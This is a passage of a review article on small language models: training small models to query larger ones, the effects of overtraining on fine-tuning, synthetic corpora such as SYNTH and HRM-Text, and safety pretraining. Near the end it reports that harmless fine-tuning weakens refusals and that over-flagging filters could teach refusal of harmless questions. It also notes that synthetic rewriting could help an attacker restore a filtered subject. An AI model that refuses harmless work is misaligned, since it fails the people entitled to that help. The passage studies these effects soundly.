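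A small model's ability to use help well appears to be partly trainable. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to query stronger models for information when it could not solve a problem alone. The stronger models received only the query, not the original problem, so Qwen3-4B still had to identify what information it needed. The researchers first trained it on examples in which a query had turned a failed attempt into a success, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers but reduced the reward when the help was expensive.

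On 1,158 hard problems, the trained model solved 46.0% in at least one of eight attempts, up from 21.2%. Qwen3-14B solved 41.6% and cost 2.7 times as much to run. However, the trained model solved only 16.9% on a single attempt. It is close to Karpathy's idea of a cognitive core that looks up what it doesn't know, but it depended on much larger models for its information.

### Fine-tuning after long pretraining

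In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that training a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends can make it perform worse after fine-tuning. They gave the same kind of instruction tuning to versions of OLMo-1B that its developers had saved at different points in pretraining.

More pretraining always helped before tuning, but after tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on several tests of reasoning and general knowledge. This put it level with a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion. The decline appeared beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter.

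The problem did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may still develop it with more training, because this one was trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter. If the threshold grew in proportion to model size, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it at about 17.5 trillion tokens, but Springer and colleagues didn't establish how it grows.

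The likely cause is that longer pretraining leaves the weights more sensitive to change. If fine-tuning changes the weights $\theta$ by $\Delta$, the loss on the original pretraining text rises by approximately

$$L(\theta+\Delta) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H\,\Delta$$

where $H$ is a matrix describing how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The model forgets more if fine-tuning moves the weights further or if the loss curves more sharply along the way. Doubling the change quadruples the damage.

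Springer and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the weights of networks with 15 to 90 million parameters. The same amount of noise did more harm to networks pretrained on more text, and eventually this harm outweighed the benefit of the additional text. A lower learning rate in fine-tuning reduced the forgetting, but sometimes the model learned the new task less well.

As with quantisation, the pretraining schedule may be responsible for much of this. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) examined saved versions of SmolLM3. The model's sensitivity stayed level while its learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. The researchers say they can't prove causation, but the timing is good evidence that the token count isn't the only cause.

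The amount of text may also matter. In Springer and colleagues' smaller experiments, every network finished with a learning rate of zero, yet sensitivity still grew with longer training. Longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, though, so the experiments don't fully separate the effect of more text from that of low learning rates.

Developers may be able to prevent much of the damage cheaply. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, used a training method that looks for weights that still work after a small change:

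$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

At each step, the algorithm moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation per step, so the researchers used it only for the last 50 billion tokens of training, on a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that had already seen 4 trillion. This added only a little over 1% to the total computation.

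Compared with ordinary training on the same number of tokens, the method reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics and by 40% after 4-bit quantisation. In networks with 60 million parameters, Watts and colleagues also found that a higher peak learning rate or a shorter final decay reduced forgetting, even when the change made the base model slightly worse. The base model with the lowest loss may therefore not be the best choice for a developer who expects others to fine-tune a small model.

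All three papers measure how well a model keeps its existing abilities. Two of them call tests outside the fine-tuning data "out-of-distribution", but these tests are ordinary benchmarks rather than shifted inputs.

### What survives a reduction in size

Smaller models best retain the ability to use short, relevant text in the prompt. They can also still make inferences about unseen examples if they are large enough for the knowledge involved, though the smallest Minitron model lost much of its ability at school mathematics when it was pruned. Robustness to shifted inputs is the least secure, because a compressed model can lose it without any drop in its ordinary test scores. How well a model adapts through fine-tuning seems to depend at least as much on the length and schedule of its training as on its size.

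The studies conflict most clearly on which models benefit most from help. Lee and colleagues found that larger models made better use of hints, while in Alkiek and colleagues' medical test the smallest models gained the most. Part of the disagreement comes from how they measured the gain, because the smallest models had more wrong answers to correct. The instructions corrected 33% of wrong answers for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen and 25% for the 4-billion one, but 29% for the smaller Gemma and 32% for the larger. By this measure, neither larger nor smaller models had a consistent advantage.

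The tasks also differed. A medical exam question may depend on one fact, and the instructions stated that fact before the model began to answer. Lee and colleagues inserted their hints into long reasoning that had already gone wrong, so the model also had to notice the mistake and change its approach. A small model with a good reference collection may therefore be adequate for questions that a fact can settle, but a larger model is still better for long problems that require it to revise its own work.

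## Small base models trained on cleaner data

Pruning and distillation both begin with a model trained on much of the web. A developer can instead train a small model from random weights on selected or rewritten text. Some models made this way now score higher in mathematics than general models several times their size, though they tend to have less general knowledge. Larger models generated or graded much of their training text, so the saving depends on whether that work is counted in the cost.

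### What "clean" can mean

"Clean" text can mean text that is well written, free of harmful content, or low in incidental facts. Clear instructions for making a nerve agent are well written but harmful, while a list of museum opening dates is harmless but consists entirely of incidental facts.

Public training corpora differ in similar ways. For *It's All Training* (2026), researchers at the French AI company Pleias used a separate model to rate samples from several corpora. Wikipedia text got top marks for safety but contained little explicit reasoning, while filtered web text contained more reasoning but scored lower on safety.

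Better-written training data should help a model learn more from each token, and removing harmful text should make the model safer. Removing incidental facts should free parameters for other uses, if reasoning doesn't depend on those facts.

### How small a reasoning model could be

Karpathy's cognitive core depends on that last condition. In June 2025 he described it as a model with a few billion parameters, according to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core*. Later that year, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he lowered the figure to one billion. He thought that in 20 years people could have a productive conversation with a model of that size, and that it would identify which facts it had to look up.

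Karpathy thinks pretraining does two unrelated things, storing knowledge and building the internal procedures that let a model solve problems and learn from its prompt. He calls most of the effort of compressing web text "memory work instead of cognitive work". He also suspects that stored knowledge hinders models, because they rely on it too much and struggle with tasks unlike anything on the internet.

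The figure of one billion is a guess. Patel pointed out that an open model with 20 billion parameters already outperformed the original GPT-4, and asked why the core wouldn't shrink much further. Karpathy answered that it should take "at least a billion knobs to do something interesting". He would also keep some basic knowledge in the model so that it can reason without looking everything up.

In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke doubts that anyone can neatly separate reasoning from facts. He sees the appeal of doing so, since a model that picks out the most important email in an inbox shouldn't need to compute with weights that store facts about the kings of England. But he argues that people learn a technique from concrete examples before they can apply it generally, so a model without the examples may lose the technique too. Good reasoning may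 also need broad concepts that only a larger model has room for.

Earlier evidence gives each of them some support. When Merullo and colleagues edited a model's weights to suppress memorised text, the model kept its logical reasoning but got worse at arithmetic. The networks that Michaud and colleagues built could learn a hard skill only alongside simpler ones that looked unnecessary. Both experiments were about how skills depend on one another, but neither trained a language model on text with few facts. The small models below are a closer test, although their developers all left plenty of facts in the training data.

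### Synthetic textbooks

Microsoft's Phi models were an early attempt to train small models on cleaner data. Phi-1.5, from 2023, has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained mostly on synthetic textbooks written by another language model. It matched the scores of much larger models. The Cosmopedia project later reproduced the recipe with public data.

This kind of training seems to help most with mathematics, where Phi-2 far outscored Nvidia's pruned Minitron 4B despite a similar MMLU score.

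The drawback was repetition, which Pleias attributes to rewriting material with a single template, the textbook, so that the text varies too little. Later Phi models again included selected web pages. The recent Phi-4-mini has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on about 5 trillion tokens, so it is no longer an example of a small model trained on a small, clean corpus.

### SYNTH and a chosen set of facts

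Pleias returned to fully synthetic training with a corpus called SYNTH, built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Most came from a volunteer-maintained list of the most important subjects. Pleias added articles on law, medicine and chemistry to fill gaps, and some practical material such as recipes. The European Open Source AI Index dates Pleias's Baguettotron model to November 2025, and lists public data and weights but no training code.

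These source texts contain only about 80 million tokens. A fine-tuned model with 12 billion parameters wrote questions about each passage, varying the difficulty, the language and the kind of person asking. A second model received each question with its passage and a related passage, then wrote out reasoning and an answer. For a fifth of the questions, the right response was to refuse, correct the user or express doubt. The questions, reasoning and answers, together with other exercises such as arithmetic and editing, came to almost 80 billion tokens.

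Pleias trained four models on this text, with no separate post-training. Three are ordinary models with 56, 321 and 594 million parameters. The fourth is a mixture-of-experts model with 13.2 billion parameters, of which 1.05 billion are active.

To test fact recall, Pleias asked each model what it knew about 500 subjects and had another model check every claim against Wikipedia. Many claims were neither confirmed nor contradicted by the article, so the table gives two scores:

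| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Correct, of claims the article settles | Correct, of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, ordinary | 594 million | 158 billion | 79.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 65.7% | 31.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 5 trillion | 77.4% | 29.5% |
| SYNTH, mixture of experts | 13.2 billion (1.05 active) | 50 billion | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| OLMoE | 7 billion (1 active) | 5.1 trillion | 82.6% | 33.4% |

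The SYNTH models had a large advantage here, because all 500 subjects came from the articles behind their training text. Pleias then tried 600 subjects from outside that set. The SYNTH mixture-of-experts model declined to answer about 67% of them, compared with 20% of the familiar subjects, and its accuracy on the claims that could be settled fell from 82% to 62%. OLMoE, which trained on web text, declined only 7% of the 600 and was 81% accurate.

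SYNTH teaches a limited, deliberately chosen set of facts many times over, so it is not low in facts. Each passage yielded about 100 questions, and the 594-million-parameter model was trained on the corpus for about two passes. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks also stored facts far more efficiently when the training data repeated them often, with little junk in between.

The high rate of declined answers fits another part of Karpathy's idea, that a small model should know what it doesn't know. SYNTH's reasoning passages contain symbols for confidence and doubt. In the three larger models, answers were less accurate when symbols of doubt outnumbered symbols of confidence. The 56-million-parameter model showed no such pattern, so this ability may require a larger model.

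On general tests, the 594-million-parameter model came close to Qwen3-0.6B after training on less than 0.5% as much text. It was 4.7 points behind on 22 multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points behind on eight tests with open answers. The larger gaps were on tests that depend on broad knowledge of the web.

A more controlled experiment used the same 594-million-parameter design with different text. Pleias trained one copy on English Wikipedia and another on educational documents, then trained both on about 100 million tokens of questions and conversations. They scored 16 to 17 points below the SYNTH model on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points below it on open answers. Wikipedia is already well written and mostly harmless, so this is good evidence that turning text into questions, reasoning and answers helps a small model. Some of the gap may come from the SYNTH model's greater familiarity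 with the format, because it was trained on questions and conversations throughout.

Pleias also retrained the model without the reasoning passages. Fact recall hardly changed, but scores fell by 10 points on NuclearQA, a test of reasoning in a technical field, and by 9 points on a test of truthfulness. A developer can apparently improve reasoning without adding facts, at least at this size.

The same process can add a subject later. Pleias turned about 93 million tokens of telecommunications text into 460 million synthetic tokens and fine-tuned the 594-million-parameter model on them, which raised its score on a telecommunications test from 41.6% to 56.7%. The process is useful to a company with little text of its own. It would probably also help an attacker restore a subject that a developer had filtered out, because it turns a small collection of papers into a larger and more varied one.

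### HRM-Text

The most striking mathematics scores come from a one-billion-parameter model that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *HRM-Text*. They trained it on 40 billion unique tokens, repeating some to reach 60 billion. Training took 46 hours on 16 H100 chips and cost an estimated $1,472.

HRM-Text contains a fast module and a slow one. For each token, the fast module runs three times and the slow one once, and then the model repeats the cycle. Reusing the modules adds no parameters, so the model still takes up little memory, but each token needs about four times as much computation as in an ordinary model of the same size.

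The training text consisted entirely of instructions and responses from public collections, including SYNTH and sets of mathematics problems, puzzles and general language tasks. The training loss covered only the responses. The model could also process each instruction in both directions, whereas most language models process text only from left to right.

The table compares it with other small open models. MATH contains harder problems than GSM8K.

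| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text | 1 billion | 60 billion | 84.5% | 56.2% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2 billion | 36 trillion | 53.0% | 34.2% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 9 trillion | 77.7% | 48.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 4 trillion | 38.4% | 24.2% | 59.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 75.5% | 40.0% | 65.8% |

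HRM-Text beat all four models at mathematics, including one seven times its size, but two of them did better on MMLU. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that developers could partly separate reasoning from factual knowledge. They suggest pairing a compact reasoning model with an external or learned memory, which they haven't yet built.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. MMLU scores depend on reasoning as well as knowledge. None of the eight published tests measures factual recall without supplying answer options or a passage, so we can't tell how many facts HRM-Text stores. The mathematics scores also come from a model trained intensively on similar problems, whereas general models are trained mostly on other kinds of text.

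Much of the gain came from how the model learned from its text. An ordinary one-billion-parameter model with the same training compute and the same kind of data scored 75.1% on GSM8K and 53.2% on MMLU. When it was also trained to predict the instructions and processed them only from left to right, it scored 48.4% and 40.6%. The recurrent design improved on the best ordinary results by another 9 points on GSM8K and 8 on MMLU.

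Test questions may also have leaked into the training text. Wang and colleagues searched for strings of 13 or 20 tokens that appeared in both. In nearly a third of the questions in DROP, a reading test, at least 80% of the tokens were part of 13-token strings that also appeared in the training text. The effect on the score was small. The model got 81.1% on questions with no overlap and 82.3% overall. They found no significant effect on the other tests. But a search for identical strings can't detect paraphrased questions, and synthetic text may well contain them, since the models that generate it may have been trained on the tests.

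Google's newer Gemma 4 E2B shows a similar imbalance. In Alkiek and colleagues' experiments, it came close to GPT-5 in mathematics without any help but was far behind in medicine and law.

### Text cleaned for harm

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to make a small model safer through its pretraining text. They started from the training mixture of SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, and scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample, and two smaller classifiers scored the rest. Each page got the higher of the two classifiers' scores, because missing a harmful page seemed worse than flagging a harmless one.

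Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to add context and explain why the subject was sensitive. For example, it turned a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons. Llama then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

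After pretraining, they taught every model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned each one on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken refusals by accident, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests:

| Pretraining text | Complied with harmful requests | GSM8K | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 38.8% | 7.0% | 35.2% | 27.4% |
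| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 5.7% | 34.6% | 27.1% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 7.7% | 33.0% | 28.7% |
| With refusals and moral lessons as well | 20.0% | 4.7% | 33.3% | 28.8% |

Removing harmful pages alone made the model slightly worse at refusing. Maini and colleagues explain that the model hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never seen them. The difference is only five percentage points, but it is consistent with other evidence that models need some exposure to toxic text to learn to handle it.

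Another method kept unsafe text but labelled it by inserting a special marker at 5% of the positions. While generating an answer, the system estimated how likely each possible continuation was to lead to the marker and discarded the riskiest half, which reduced compliance to 8.4%. When the marker was introduced only during later fine-tuning, compliance was about 30%, so the timing seems to matter.

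The full set of safety changes had little effect on average ability, which was 42.9%, compared with 42.8% for the original mixture. But recall on TriviaQA fell by about two points, and GSM8K fell from an already low 7.0% to 4.7%. MMLU scores were so close to the 25% expected from guessing that they couldn't have shown much damage.

These results concern the model's willingness to help and don't show that it lacked dangerous knowledge. A model this weak might comply with a request for weapon instructions but give useless ones.

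### What the large models cost

Writing SYNTH probably took more computation than training all four of Pleias's models on it. If models with 12 billion parameters wrote all 80 billion tokens, the number of operations was about

$$2 \times (12\times10^9) \times (80\times10^9) \approx 1.9\times10^{21}$$

Training the 594-million-parameter model took $5.6\times10^{20}$ operations, and training all four models took about $1.3\times10^{21}$. *Synthetic Pretraining*, a post on Vintage Data, the blog of one of SYNTH's creators, calls data "a significant part of compute budget".

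Writing the corpus and training the 594-million-parameter model on it took about one-fiftieth of the computation used to train Qwen3-0.6B on 36 trillion tokens. This comparison leaves out the pretraining of the models that wrote SYNTH, and of the larger model whose answers served as examples for them. HRM-Text's $1,472 likewise leaves out the cost of creating its training collections, parts of which came from other language models.

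Those costs don't affect the choice of a developer who starts today, because the models and corpora already exist. Sharing a corpus also spreads its cost over more models than ordinary distillation does. In ordinary distillation, the developer has to run the teacher for every new student, whereas Pleias generated SYNTH once and the developers of HRM-Text could reuse it for free. But these small models don't show that the field could have skipped large ones, and Karpathy thinks even his core will probably be distilled from a better model.

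The model that rewrites the text may not have to be large. According to *It's All Training*, *BeyondWeb* (2025) found diminishing returns from rewriting models with more than about 3 billion parameters. Saponati (2026), in *building a cognitive core 1*, used a Qwen model with only 0.8 billion parameters to rewrite mathematical text for training new models of the same size. The new models needed 3 to 6 times fewer tokens to match the final GSM8K score of a model trained on the original text, and about 2.5 times fewer to match its score on a set of 500 harder problems.

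Generating a token takes about a third of the computation of training a model of the same size on it. If the rewritten text is as long as the original, reading the original takes another third. The saving in computation would then be about 1.8 to 3.6 times on GSM8K and 1.5 times on the harder problems. This gain is modest, and the Qwen model had already been pretrained. Saponati does not establish how much of the benefit comes from better formatting and how much from knowledge that the Qwen model passed on.

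### What passes from teacher to student

A model trained on synthetic text can pick up mistakes from the model that wrote it, so Pleias tied every factual answer to a Wikipedia passage. Even so, 11% of the 594-million-parameter model's claims about familiar subjects contradicted the relevant article. Many of these errors may come from the model recalling its training text poorly, but the experiment can't separate them from errors in the text itself.

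A student model can also inherit a narrow range of ideas from its teacher, which is harder to notice. Karpathy gives the example that ChatGPT, when asked for a joke, tells one of about three. If a model writes ten reflections on the same chapter, each may look sensible, but they will be nearly identical, and training on too much of this text makes a model worse. Pleias saw the same problem when it prompted one large model for questions, so it fine-tuned the question writer to follow randomly chosen requirements. This increases variety along the dimensions that the developer thought to specify, but perhaps not along others.

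Models that grade text have biases too. When Maini and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B as a classifier, it gave a harmfulness score of 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. They chose a Qwen model instead, but their combined filter still flagged too many harmless pages. If a developer turns such pages into refusals, a model trained on them could learn to refuse harmless questions. Maini and colleagues found no such effect in a test on 300 harmless requests, although they mention a modest one elsewhere in the paper.

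For content removal, the main concern is that a teacher model may add knowledge that was missing from the source text. The models that wrote SYNTH knew far more than its 58,698 articles contain. When Pleias tested its largest model on subjects outside those articles, it usually declined to answer, which suggests that it learned little of this extra knowledge. But when it did answer, most of its checkable claims were correct. It may have guessed them, or learned them from related articles or from what the teacher added. A developer who wanted to exclude hazardous biology would therefore have to filter the generated text as well as the sources.
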